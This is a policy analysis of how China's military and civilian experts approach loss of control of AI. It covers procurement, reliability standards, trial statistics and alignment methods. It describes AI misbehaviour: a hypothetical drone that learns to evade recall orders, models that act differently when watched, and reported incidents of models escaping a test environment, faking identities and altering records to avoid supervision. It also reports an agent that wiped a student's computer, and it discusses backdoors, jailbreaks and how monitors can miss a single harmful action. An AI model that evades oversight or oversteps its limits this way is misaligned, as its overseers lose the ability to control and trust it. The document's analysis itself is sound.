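Suppose a reconnaissance drone fails to return when its unit recalls it. Jamming may have blocked the order, or a navigation fault may have sent the drone the wrong way. The drone's software may also have learned during training to avoid recall orders. If its developers trained it in a simulator that gave it points for every photograph, a recall order would have stopped the points by ending the flight. Because these orders usually came when fuel ran low, the software could have learned to respond to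 low fuel by flying behind a ridge, where the radio could not reach it.

The flight log would record "signal lost" in both the first and third cases, so investigators could easily blame the radio for behavior caused by training. They could check by comparing flights over the same terrain. If the signal drops on 5 percent of flights with plenty of fuel and on 30 percent of flights with little, the radio is probably not to blame. But nobody is likely to make that comparison unless they already suspect that the drone might be avoiding its orders.

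When PLA authors specify what they mean, they usually mean one of the first two. Takagi's phrase about weapons acting contrary to the operator's intentions would cover all three. The remedies he reports, such as preventing flaws in manufacture and keeping weapons under human control, do not show which one the authors meant. Better manufacturing would not fix the simulator's scoring rule, and human control would help only if the drone stayed within range.

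### What PLA authors wrote in 2026

A *PLA Daily* article came closer to the third meaning in August 2026. In *把握军事智能体建设规律* ("Grasping the laws of building military agents"), Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao (2026) discuss military AI agents, by which they mean combinations of hardware, algorithms and rules that can identify targets, assess a situation and plan actions on their own. They name loss of control as the first of three risks. The more autonomous an agent is, they write, the less predictable it becomes and the more likely it is to "depart from its predetermined goals". They warn that the consequences could be irreparable or set off a catastrophic chain reaction.

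The essay clearly states that the danger grows with ability, a pattern that a jammed radio would not produce. But it does not explain why an agent would depart from its goals. The Chinese word used, 目标, means both "goal" and "target", and it appears earlier in the essay in the phrase for target recognition. "Goals" is the more natural reading, but an officer thinking of missiles could take the sentence to be about hitting the wrong thing. The essay does not mention deception, or an agent that behaves well only under supervision.

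Their remedies are general. They want safety built into every stage of development, with several "safety valves" and emergency mechanisms, ethical red lines, and commanders who keep up their own skills. They also see "huge potential" in an agent's ability to keep improving its own algorithms in combat, which they treat as one of its defining features. They admit that this makes the agent's workings harder to understand, but they do not discuss who would approve the changes, even though an agent could be running different algorithms within months of passing its safety tests.

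Civilian experts have been stricter about this. Li (2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, reported for *China Youth Daily* that a speaker at a national computing conference proposed "four nos" for AI. Under these rules, an AI system could plan for itself but not rewrite its final goals, improve itself but not approve its own evolution, and use resources and tools but not give itself more resources or wider permissions.

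The June 2026 article on sycophancy, which the South China Morning Post reported, illustrates the third meaning better in one respect than the essay on agents does, because it gave a cause for the behaviour. It did not call flattery a loss of control, so a search for that term could easily miss it.

A third article, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Mastering the fine steed of AI") by Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua (2026), adds little to the official formula. Published in *PLA Daily* on 29 July, it explains how to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", words that Xi had just used at the World AI Conference. The new threats it lists are algorithmic discrimination, data poisoning and deepfakes. It does not mention OpenAI's disclosure, days earlier, that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for material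 about the test.

### Reading what the authors leave to others

Chinese authors often raise a sensitive subject by summarising what foreigners have said about it. Rong and Hu do this at the most alarming points of their essay. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he has never seen a lesser intelligence control a greater one, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as saying that computers would not need killer robots because they could get people to pull the trigger. Their warning about nuclear escalation comes from an American wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They then ask in their own voice whether humans could truly control a powerful AGI, and leave the question open.

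Quoting foreigners gives an author some protection, because he can tell an editor who objects that the opinion was Hinton's. It can also be ordinary scholarship, since much of the published research on the subject comes from abroad. What an author adds after the quotation is better evidence of his own view. Rong and Hu add that AI must remain subject to human control and that the PLA needs stronger oversight, which suggests that they took Hinton seriously. They also say that guarding against an enemy's AGI is among the first priorities, so besides losing control of AI they have the more conventional fear of losing a race.

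Chinese writers can also use a foreign example to criticise the country it came from. Zhong Yan (2026) discussed the OpenAI incident in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI runs out of control?"), on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. Zhong explained the incident with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips because making them is its only goal. The third meaning of loss of control has thus appeared in a prominent Party outlet. Zhong then blamed American policy for leaving AI to the market, and called the incident proof of where that leads. Zhong understood the problem but did not conclude that Chinese systems might have it too.

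Readers can also miss a warning because of where it appears in an article. Kong and colleagues discuss risks in the last of four parts, after definitions, technology and methods of use. In the introduction they say only that they will discuss "risk prevention", so someone who read only the introduction would not learn that they discuss loss of control. The RAND team had the same problem with every journal article for which it could read only the abstract.

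Counts can also exaggerate how many authors are concerned. Xinhua and other outlets reprint many *PLA Daily* articles, so one author's warning can look like several. An author who writes that AI must be controllable may also only be repeating Xi. The phrase is more informative when the author adds something beyond Xi's wording, such as a cause, a test or an example from a Chinese unit.

### Three explanations for the silence

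Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell why PLA researchers write so little about these topics. They offer three possibilities: the researchers may lack interest or not appreciate the risks, they may discuss these topics only in classified or internal journals, or the PLA may leave some of them to civilian specialists.

Civilian specialists do discuss AI that acts against its users' intentions. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu Naying of CAICT, a state research institute, wrote that some models had faked identities and altered records to avoid supervision. In CAICT's own tests, some leading models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu argued that alignment must cover what models do as well as what they say, and that writing "do not go online" in a prompt is no substitute for disconnecting the network.

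In CCTV News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), Zeng Yi of Renmin University said the AI in the OpenAI incident meant no harm to anyone, but had learned unacceptable methods from human behaviour recorded online, and nobody had effectively taught it not to use them. Other civilians treat this as a security problem. At the conference Li covered, Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, said he never worries about how wicked an agent is, because agents are clever but naive and easily misled. At the same conference, Xu Ke of Tsinghua University described an agent that nobody seems to have misled. A student told it to reproduce a software flaw inside an isolated environment, but it tried the flaw on his work computer and wiped the data.

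These articles and the warnings in *PLA Daily* itself make a general ban on the subject unlikely, but a narrower restriction is still quite possible. Zeng's example, given on state television, was an American company's model, and Xu's was a student's computer. An officer who described a PLA drone swarm that ignored its orders would be revealing a weakness in a weapon. If a restriction explains the lack of Chinese military examples, then open articles should stay general but occasionally refer to internal studies, and researchers who start on the subject should stop publishing about it. *PLA Daily* has so far printed general warnings without any such examples, which is consistent with a restriction. But authors who had no examples, or had never looked for any, would write the same way.

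Teaching material might be better evidence of whether officers appreciate the risk, because it has to reach many people and is harder to keep secret than test results. PLA writers in the RAND review want standard AI courses. If those courses covered hallucinations and hacking but not models that behave differently when nobody is checking, ignorance would become a more likely explanation. Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, which Wang and colleagues suggest for these neglected subjects, could also help. An American participant could ask how the PLA would have classified the OpenAI incident. An officer who called it a failure of network isolation would be partly right but would have missed why the models tried to get out.

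The explanation may differ between authors. Hu Xiaofeng understands the problem of controlling AGI, having published the question about it under his own name, but an engineer who tunes formation algorithms may never have had reason to think about it.

Staff of the National University of Defense Technology helped Tsinghua write its glossary of AI terms, which is some sign of a division of labour between the PLA and civilians. Stronger evidence would be PLA authors citing tests like CAICT's, or PLA units asking civilian institutes to examine their models. This explanation sounds the most reassuring of the three, but it leaves a gap in testing. CAICT can test the models that companies release, but its published results don't show how a model behaves after the PLA has retrained it on secret data and connected it to a command system. If officers assume that civilians have dealt with the problem,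 and the civilians have no access to the military versions, nobody will have tested those versions for it.

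## How reliability becomes a requirement in procurement, standards and testing

Testing the military versions of a model requires someone to turn a warning in *PLA Daily* into a pass-or-fail condition in a contract, run the test, and reject the system if it fails.

The military's original concern can get lost when it is turned into a procurement requirement. Suppose coastal-defence officers want ship-recognition software that can spot warships disguised as freighters. The purchasing office needs something it can measure, so it asks for "high reliability" and a detection rate of 95 percent. The supplier has thousands of photographs of undisguised ships and almost none of disguised ones. It trains and tests the software on those photographs, the software scores 96 percent, and the supplier gets paid. The software has met the reliability requirement, but nobody has tested whether it can spot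 a disguised warship.

### From a stated need to a fault report

Rules that the CMC brought into force in February 2022 require three kinds of test for PLA equipment. Performance tests check the equipment against its specification. In operational tests, troops use it in conditions meant to resemble war, and the PLA approves it for general issue only after these tests. In-service assessment continues in the units that receive it. The CMC's Equipment Development Department oversees this system, and the services manage much of their own equipment.

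In 2023, the Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission above the existing bodies to tighten its command of the whole field, according to IGCC (2025), a research institute of the University of California. A commission at that level can influence which technologies get money, but it is unlikely to review the test plan for an individual system such as a ship classifier.

In outline, the steps and the openings for a safety specialist look like this:

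| Step | Who usually decides | What a safety specialist could change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated need | The units that will use the system, their service, and the CMC for major equipment | Which failures count as unacceptable |
| Tender | The purchasing office | Measurable limits, test conditions, access to the model |
| Development | The supplier | Training data, and what the training rewards |
| Test | A test base or outside laboratory | Hidden test cases, rules for retests |
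| Acceptance | The buyer, often through officers stationed at the supplier | Refusal of a system with an unexplained failure |
| Fielding | The service, or the CMC for major equipment | Limits on where and how units use it |
| Fault report | The unit and the supplier | What investigators look for, and whether the system stays in use |

For a small software purchase, one unit may fill most of these roles and may have no one who knows how to test a neural network.

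A specialist could probably change the most with the least effort at the tender stage. A tester who later discovers that disguised ships fool the classifier can report it, but the supplier can answer that the contract never mentioned disguises. Finding some faults, however, requires access during development. The drone learned to avoid recall orders because its simulator gave it points for photographs, and a tester who saw only the finished drone would have little chance of guessing that.

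### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Tenders show which of the PLA's concerns about AI reach procurement. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, which describe what the buyer wants and invite companies to bid. The researchers found the requests with keywords and a language model, then read many of them by hand, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

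The PLA's buyers made widely varied requests. One was for software that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for sonar analysis to identify submarines, forecasts of social unrest based on news and social media, robot dogs for surveillance, and a deepfake generator that could draw on material in at least ten languages. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

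Probasco and colleagues do not report how often the PLA asks for explainability, robustness or testing. They also chose not to count requests by technique or military task, because many were vague or covered several at once. None of the requests they describe requires a model to explain its outputs, although explainability was the most common heading in Bresnick's table of worries.

Several buyers did want robustness, though they usually used other terms for it. They asked for face recognition that resists spoofing, algorithms that counteract jamming, and a battlefield data network with "high reliability". One buyer of a deepfake detector wanted four detection models and three benchmark datasets, which are standard sets of examples for measuring performance.

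The most exact demands were for cameras. Some buyers wanted an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and the ability to recognise a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97 percent accuracy. Requirements this exact are much harder to write into a tender for the systems that draw the most concern in *PLA Daily*, such as software that recommends where to send a fleet, because officers may disagree even after the battle about whether a recommendation was an error.

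The lack of requests for explainability is only weak evidence that the PLA does not want it. The study covers unclassified documents, and a buyer may put its test conditions in a technical annex or in the final contract. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual ones because they are sensitive, so others cannot easily search them for safety terms.

Many requests set a deadline of only three to six months and a small budget. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out prototypes and does not expect every one to work. A prototype that stays in a laboratory needs little testing, but if officers start to use it, they may be relying on testing that was only adequate for an experiment. The study has no information on which systems went into service or how well they performed.

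### Who does the work, and who checks it

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who wins such work, using 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. It identifies 1,560 winners and analyzes the 338 that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that reported no state ownership, though some almost certainly have state ties they do not advertise.

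Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did. But their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with about $747,000 for state-owned companies. The electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company. The leading nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a decision-support system.

A varied group of suppliers could help safety work, since civilian AI companies may already employ people who know how to attack and test models. But having varied suppliers also makes responsibility harder to trace. For example, some requests in the *Wish List* study are for DeepSeek's models. A small company that installs one can download and adjust it, but did not train the original and may not know what that training rewarded.

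At least two of the award notices were for verification work. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the PLA, received almost $700,000 in November 2023 for the "design and verification" of an algorithm. Rainbow UAV Technology, which makes the Rainbow series of military drones, won a contract to develop measures and a model for verifying the performance of a sensor payload on the Rainbow-4. Both contracts gave verification work to the developer of the algorithm or drone involved.

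Having the drone's maker help write the test may be sensible, because the maker knows the drone best. But the maker could leave out conditions in which the drone does badly, even without meaning to. The award notices do not show whether the PLA had anyone else repeat the work.

### Military standards written for hardware

A buyer that cannot write its own test conditions can refer to a standard. China's national military standards are labelled GJB, short for *guojia junyong biaozhun* (国家军用标准). They specify how suppliers should design, document and test everything from connectors to software, and many are binding on a supplier because a contract cites them. GJB 9001C covers quality management, GJB 899A reliability tests, and GJB 841 the reporting, analysis and correction of faults.

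The test plans in GJB 899A suit a radar better than a neural network. Testers run the equipment for a certain time, count the breakdowns, and compare the result with a required average time between failures. The plans balance the buyer's risk of accepting bad equipment against the maker's risk of having good equipment rejected. The calculation assumes that breakdowns happen at random and at a steady average rate, which is roughly true of a radar with many electronic parts.

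A neural network does not wear out, so its failures depend on its inputs rather than on how long it runs. If it misidentifies an image today, it will normally misidentify the same image tomorrow, and running it for another 1,000 hours on familiar images will reveal nothing new.

The Chinese experts in Bresnick's review thought that military standards lagged behind development. They said the standardization of intelligent weapons was at an early stage, and complained that developers were building unmanned boats and underwater drones without robust standards. One article described development as taking place in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Much of the concern was about whether systems could work together, which also matters for safety. If one drone reports confidence on a scale of 0 to 1 and another on a scale of 0 to 100, a program that combines their reports without converting the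 scales could treat a doubtful sighting as nearly certain.

Some of these experts wanted new organisations to write standards for algorithms, data and the testing of intelligent weapons. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, has since begun writing such standards. Its *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) defines a system as reliable if it keeps its performance within acceptable limits when data drifts, enemies interfere or components fail. This definition includes much of what engineers usually call robustness.

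The standard lists 18 kinds of test, among them adversarial samples, distribution shift, deceived sensors and patches that an attacker sticks on an object. Suppliers must also:

- record the versions of the model and its training data
- keep at least one stable older version to return to
- decide in advance what happens when the model has low confidence, such as review by a person

Tests under a contract with these terms would have caught the problem with disguised ships if the test cases had included disguises. None of the contract's test and evaluation headings covers whether the system's goal is the one its users intended.

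CICC's document is an association standard, not a GJB, so the PLA has no general duty to use it. The other standards it makes binding are all civilian. But the list of drafters suggests the defence industry takes it seriously. The list includes Beihang University, institutes from the shipbuilding, aviation and electronics industries, and an ordnance-industry centre for evaluating software. Britain's University of Warwick is also on it. A companion document, CICC's *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025), followed in November. Testability here means how easily people can detect and locate a system's faults.

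The reliability standard's formula for the chance of failure on demand divides the number of failed requests by the total number of requests. This could mislead a buyer, because a program with no failures in 30 requests gets the same result, zero, as a program with no failures in 30,000.

### Testing for backdoors and other hidden faults

The Chinese experts whom Bresnick reviewed were as critical of testing as of standards. They wrote that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every scenario, that tests were expensive and could themselves be dangerous, and that the PLA lacked standards to guide them. They recommended standard datasets for AI-enabled missiles and special facilities for unmanned equipment. Some wanted every supplier to test its own part before the parts were connected, and the whole system to be tested after that. A drone that flies well alone might still collide with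 others in a swarm.

Similar complaints continued in 2025. In *Autonomous Ability Evaluation Method for Intelligent Decision System Based on Machine Learning*, Yang, Guo and colleagues wrote that there was no perfect system for evaluating the reliability of intelligent decision-making systems. Peng, Ni and colleagues, whose team includes members of two PLA units, set out to correct shortcomings in how evaluators assess intelligent equipment in *Construction of Intelligent Equipment Capability Evaluation System*. In *Reliability Simulation Testing and Verification Technologies for Intelligent Systems*, Wang, Gao and colleagues found problems in mission modelling, evaluation and simulation platforms. The first two teams also offered their own methods.

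Connected systems behave in ways that none of their parts do alone. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this emergence in *Discussion on the Test of Intelligent Equipment System* and expect it to make testing more important. A swarm of 40 drones contains 780 pairs that might interfere with each other, and testers may also need to consider groups of three.

Some PLA researchers want AI to help with the testing. In *AI-Assisted Security Testing Techniques for Intelligent Systems* (2024), Chen, Li and two colleagues, all from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, reviewed ways to build benchmarks and generate test cases. A program that looks for inputs likely to fool a network can find faults much faster than random trials. But because it searches specifically for failures, its results do not show how often the network will fail in ordinary use.

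In their RAND review, Wang and colleagues mention an Army Research Institute framework for rating vulnerability. The framework seems narrower than that description suggests. The paper they cite for it, by Xie Tian and four co-authors (September 2024), is about evaluating defences against AI backdoors, such as one that makes a network mistake a destroyer with a painted mark for a merchant ship.

Researchers usually test a defence against backdoors by planting one themselves. Suppose the trigger is a painted mark that fools a network on 98 of 100 destroyers. After engineers apply the defence, the mark fools the network on only five, but accuracy on unmarked ships falls from 94 to 91 percent. The evaluators have to decide whether the extra security is worth the lost accuracy. They also have to try other triggers, since a defence that works against painted marks may fail against a pattern of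 radar pulses.

A buyer could use a rating of this sort to refuse any model below a certain level. Wang and colleagues do not report that any PLA contract requires such a rating.

### Why 10,000 clean trials are not enough

If a buyer wants software that fails less than once in 10,000 uses, 10,000 trials without a failure are not enough evidence. Software that fails once in 10,000 uses on average would pass all of those trials about 37 percent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

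If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p is about 3, which means that after n clean trials the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials.

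The software may be much better than the bound, since it may never fail at all. The tester just cannot claim more from that number of trials. Each failure raises the number needed:

| Failures during the test | Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 78,000 |

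This means that even good suppliers can fail the test. Software that fails once in 100,000 uses is ten times more reliable than the buyer requires, but it still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. Its supplier will be tempted to blame the failure on the test equipment, or to make a small change and restart the test.

Restarting a test is reasonable after a real repair, but the buyer needs to know how many times the supplier has done it. Software that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the supplier can try ten times, making changes that don't improve reliability, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A specialist who could make the supplier report every attempt would remove much of this problem without changing the software.

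Live trials on this scale are rarely practical. At 20 encounters a day, a navy would need more than four years to stage 30,000. A six-month contract would allow about 3,600, which gives a bound of about one in 1,200. A supplier that spent a tenth of an average $170,000 contract on 30,000 trials would have only 57 cents for each, which might pay for a recorded image or a short simulation but not for a boat and its crew.

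The requests for cameras look even more demanding, because an error rate below one in 10 million calls for 30 million error-free trials. If an error means mistaking one person for another, a tester can reach that number quickly, since photographs of 8,000 people give almost 32 million pairs to compare. But these trials are not independent, because each face appears in 7,999 pairs. The test still covers only 8,000 people, and it provides little evidence about, for example, an age group missing from the photographs.

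Using two different models can reduce the number of trials needed to show that a system is reliable. CICC requires redundancy or diversity for critical tasks, such as combining two types of neural network. If each model fails once in 100 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 10,000. Showing a failure rate of one in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure for each model. But models trained on the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes. If the second model also fails in one in ten of the first model's failures, both fail together once in 1,000 uses. To measure how often they fail together, the tester would have to test them as a pair, which would take most of the 30,000 trials needed to show a rate of one in 10,000 directly.

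### How war breaks the assumptions

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and the system stays the same. Any of these conditions could fail in war.

Trials from the same day at sea have the same weather and sensor, and often the same ships. Suppose a navy collects 300 images on each of 100 patrols, or 30,000 in total. If fog on one patrol would make the software fail on all 300 of that patrol's images, the navy has effectively run about 100 trials, and the bound is 3 percent rather than one in 10,000.

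War also brings situations that the testers left out. If 1 percent of wartime encounters are of an untested kind, and the software fails in a fifth of those, its overall failure rate is one in 500 even if it never fails in familiar situations. This is 20 times the buyer's limit, and more trials of familiar situations would not reveal it.

An enemy can make failures more common by searching for them. A failure rate of one in 10,000 is an average over the cases the testers chose. An enemy with a copy of the software, or something much like it, could try 10,000 disguises of the same general kind and have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works. It could then paint that disguise on every ship. The software would fail almost every time, even though its failure rate on the original test cases had not changed.

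Updates cause a different problem because, strictly speaking, 30,000 clean trials are evidence only about the version tested. If the supplier retrains the model every month, a tester would have to run 1,000 trials a day to finish before the next version arrived. Testers can reuse old cases to see whether an update has broken anything obvious, but developers may by then have tuned the model to those cases. A model that can recognise a test could also pass every version of it and behave differently in use.

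A buyer could ban updates, but the enemy would then have more time to study the software. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems* that the methods for maintaining the software in intelligent weapons are not adaptable enough for the battlefield. They expect AI to do some of this work autonomously. An AI that repaired a weapon's software at the front could save lives during a jamming attack, but it would create a version that no test base had tested. CICC's rule about keeping a stable older version would help if the unit had time to switch back.

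Use in the field eventually provides far more trials than any test base could. Ten units that each use a system 50 times a day reach 30,000 uses in two months. But a failure is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it. If units report a share r of all failures, then n uses without a report give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(n × r). When units report one failure in five, 30,000 uses without a report show only that the failure rate is below one in 2,000. When they report one in 100, because nobody checks the software or because officers are afraid to send bad news to their superiors, the bound rises to one in 100, the same as for 300 fully monitored trials without a failure.

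## How alignment specialists could gain authority in a military programme

A specialist who wanted those missing fault reports, or a full count of a supplier's retests, would need the power to demand them. The case for thinking that alignment specialists would have such authority (access, a budget and the power to block a deployment) in a Chinese military AGI programme, if one existed, rests on four premises:

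1. China's leaders want AI to stay under human control, and the PLA follows their lead.
2. The PLA's complaints about AI call for methods that alignment researchers have developed.
3. China has people who know those methods, and the PLA could employ them.
4. An armed force that depends on such people will let them stop a system they do not trust.

If all four claims are true, alignment specialists would gain authority in the programme. The claim about stopping systems matters most, because the other three could also be true of well-paid advisers whom nobody has to obey.

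### Political backing

Xi gave the clearest sign of political support on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In Xinhua's English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and to stay under human control at all times. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to maintain that control.

Several specialists who discussed the speech in Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum* thought it marked a change. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, said it contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control (失控) specifically in AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. She thinks they considered the dangers of advanced models remote while Chinese models lagged, and take those dangers more seriously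 now that the gap has narrowed.

Arcesati was not sure that Xi had alignment in mind. She saw one hint of it in his phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), because an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design. But a Xinhua commentary, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability"), gives technology ethics, data security and regulation as its examples of these risks. The PLA's news site carried the commentary two days later. The Chinese foreign ministry's official summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the line about human control but does not mention the armed forces.

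On 29 July, *PLA Daily* published an essay by Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua that took up the speech and discussed mastering "the fine steed of AI". The threats they list are conventional, but they also write that AI safety is fundamentally a technical problem, which technical progress must eventually solve. They want China to concentrate resources on safety technology, build a complete supply of its own, and include safety and ethics standards in AI research from the start. The essay concerns AI in general, including legislation and international cooperation, and does not discuss weapons, but an officer who wanted to hire interpretability researchers could still quote it to his superiors.

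The same essay could also be used to justify giving specialists much less authority. Wen and Yang propose an "intelligent" supervision platform that would spot threats automatically. Engineers would have to build it, but it might leave nobody with the power to reject a system. And if AI becomes safe through technical progress, slowing development looks like the wrong remedy.

The Chinese government's response to calls for a slowdown suggests that it considers AI governable. When American AI leaders renewed those calls in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. They also see dangers in it. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing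 on national security risks* (2026) quotes an assessment that agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns. Leaders who think AI is dangerous but governable have good reason to pay people to govern it, but they may have little patience with a specialist who reports that nobody yet knows how.

### Where military needs and alignment methods meet

Interpretability, a branch of alignment research, addresses PLA writers' most common complaint, that nobody can explain a network's answers. A network's internal state at each layer is a list of numbers, h. Researchers show the network thousands of images and look for a direction v, of length 1, along which h is consistently larger when a launcher is present. They then remove that direction by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, and run the rest of the network. If the score for "launcher" falls sharply, the direction helped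 to cause the answer; if it barely changes, the network was relying on something else, such as a muddy clearing in the images.

The method could also help with sycophancy. Suppose researchers can predict the losses in an exercise more accurately from a planning model's internal state than from the estimate the general received. The model's internal state then contains better information than its output, which is a problem for both the general and alignment researchers.

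But a duty officer wants to know within a minute why the screen shows "launcher", and this work can take researchers days for a single property. The officer also needs only to understand that answer, whereas an alignment researcher would want to know what else the network has learned.

Honesty training would address flattering estimates more directly. Developers ask the model for a probability, q, that something will happen, and later penalise it by (q − x)², where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true chance is p, the average penalty is:

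p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model controls only q, so it minimises its average penalty by reporting q = p. If the evidence supports a 50 percent chance that a convoy will arrive on time, but the model reports 80 percent because that would please the commander, its average penalty rises by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.34.

Training a model to be honest requires truthfully recorded outcomes. The PLA could use delivery times, breakdowns and exercise results, although false readiness reports would teach the model to predict the reports rather than the actual condition of the vehicles. It has no outcomes for an invasion of Taiwan, so developers would have to hope that a model trained to be honest about fuel deliveries would also be honest about an invasion. The PLA would also want some models to deceive an enemy, and the Party would want them to avoid certain subjects. A specialist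 would therefore be training a model to be honest with some people about some things, which would be harder to test than a model that should never lie.

Monitoring resembles guard duty, which armies understand. Suppose AI agents in a logistics command take 100,000 actions a day and the staff can check 200. If they pick at random, they have a 0.2 percent chance of checking any particular action. A monitoring program can score every action and send them the 200 most suspicious. If a harmful action has a 60 percent chance of making that list, the staff will see at least one of five such actions about 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.4⁵, if the chances are independent). This works well against an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but badly when one action could start a war, because the staff would miss that action 40 percent of the time. It also can't cover a submarine drone that has no link to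 the monitor.

The PLA already does a form of adversarial testing in its exercises, where opposing forces try to beat its own units. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), researchers at Huawei tested 32 openly available AI models with 56 jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its rules) and four attacks on the models' written reasoning, making 4.6 million calls in total. They found that later training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may systematically weaken a model's safety training. A military that retrains a company's model on its own data, or shrinks it to fit on a drone, therefore cannot rely on the company's test results.

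Military testers would also need their own definition of failure, because a planning model for a theatre command must help to plan air strikes, which a civilian chatbot should refuse to do. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models in military settings, cites the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, and the PLA would need an equivalent. Its testers would probably concentrate on what an enemy can make a model do, whereas alignment researchers also test what a model does when nobody is attacking it and there is no sign that it is being watched.

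### China's safety researchers and their military connections

China's best-known safety researchers work mainly in civilian institutions. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing organisations, is China's closest counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence pivotal but expected it to face substantial challenges at home. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the PLA among many bodies with a stake in frontier AI risk, and finds that Beijing still has no evaluator with clear authority. So even in civilian work, Chinese safety specialists mostly lack the authority that a military programme would supposedly give them.

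*Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists the Chinese institutions whose work, as of October 2024, most resembled that of the British and American AI safety institutes. Shanghai AI Lab, led by Zhou Bowen, builds safety benchmarks. CAICT's tests include one for "anti-human inclinations" in models' answers. At Tsinghua University, Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying have warned about extreme risks and are well connected to policymakers. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University, which is not on the list, co-wrote a widely read survey of alignment research in 2023.

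Some of these people have moved closer to the state's security bodies. Zhou now chairs a group on AI safety standards whose vice-chairs, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre for security testing. None of the group's five leaders comes from a PLA institution.

The documented military connections vary in strength:

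- **Peng Cheng Lab**, in Shenzhen, has close links with the Chinese military, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Its director, Gao Wen, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on technical countermeasures to the risks of AGI. The same issue of the journal carried work from the National University of Defense Technology, though this was a separate article. The US government has restricted exports to the lab, and MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* describes it as building infrastructure for military-civil fusion.
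- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)** helps to run international dialogues on AI safety. Federal Register (2025) records the US government's finding that it had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. BAAI said the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. As Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reported, it also pointed to its public research and its part in the safety dialogues.
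- **Beihang University** belongs to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities close to the defence industry. Its Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center has a department that studies the interpretability of neural networks and how large models train and reason.
- **Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Fudan University** joined a Pentagon list of risky research partners in July 2026. Kharon, a research firm, found that at least five of Shanghai Jiao Tong's schools hold licences for work of "military quality".

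None of these connections is a known military project on alignment. Gao's case comes closest, because he has written about AGI risk and runs a laboratory with military links. Beihang may be the more likely source of staff. McFaul and colleagues found that 11 of the 15 organisations that won the most PLA AI contracts were state-owned companies or defence-linked research institutions. A procurement officer who wanted an interpretability team would probably start with a university whose researchers already had clearances, even if they had never attended an AI safety conference.

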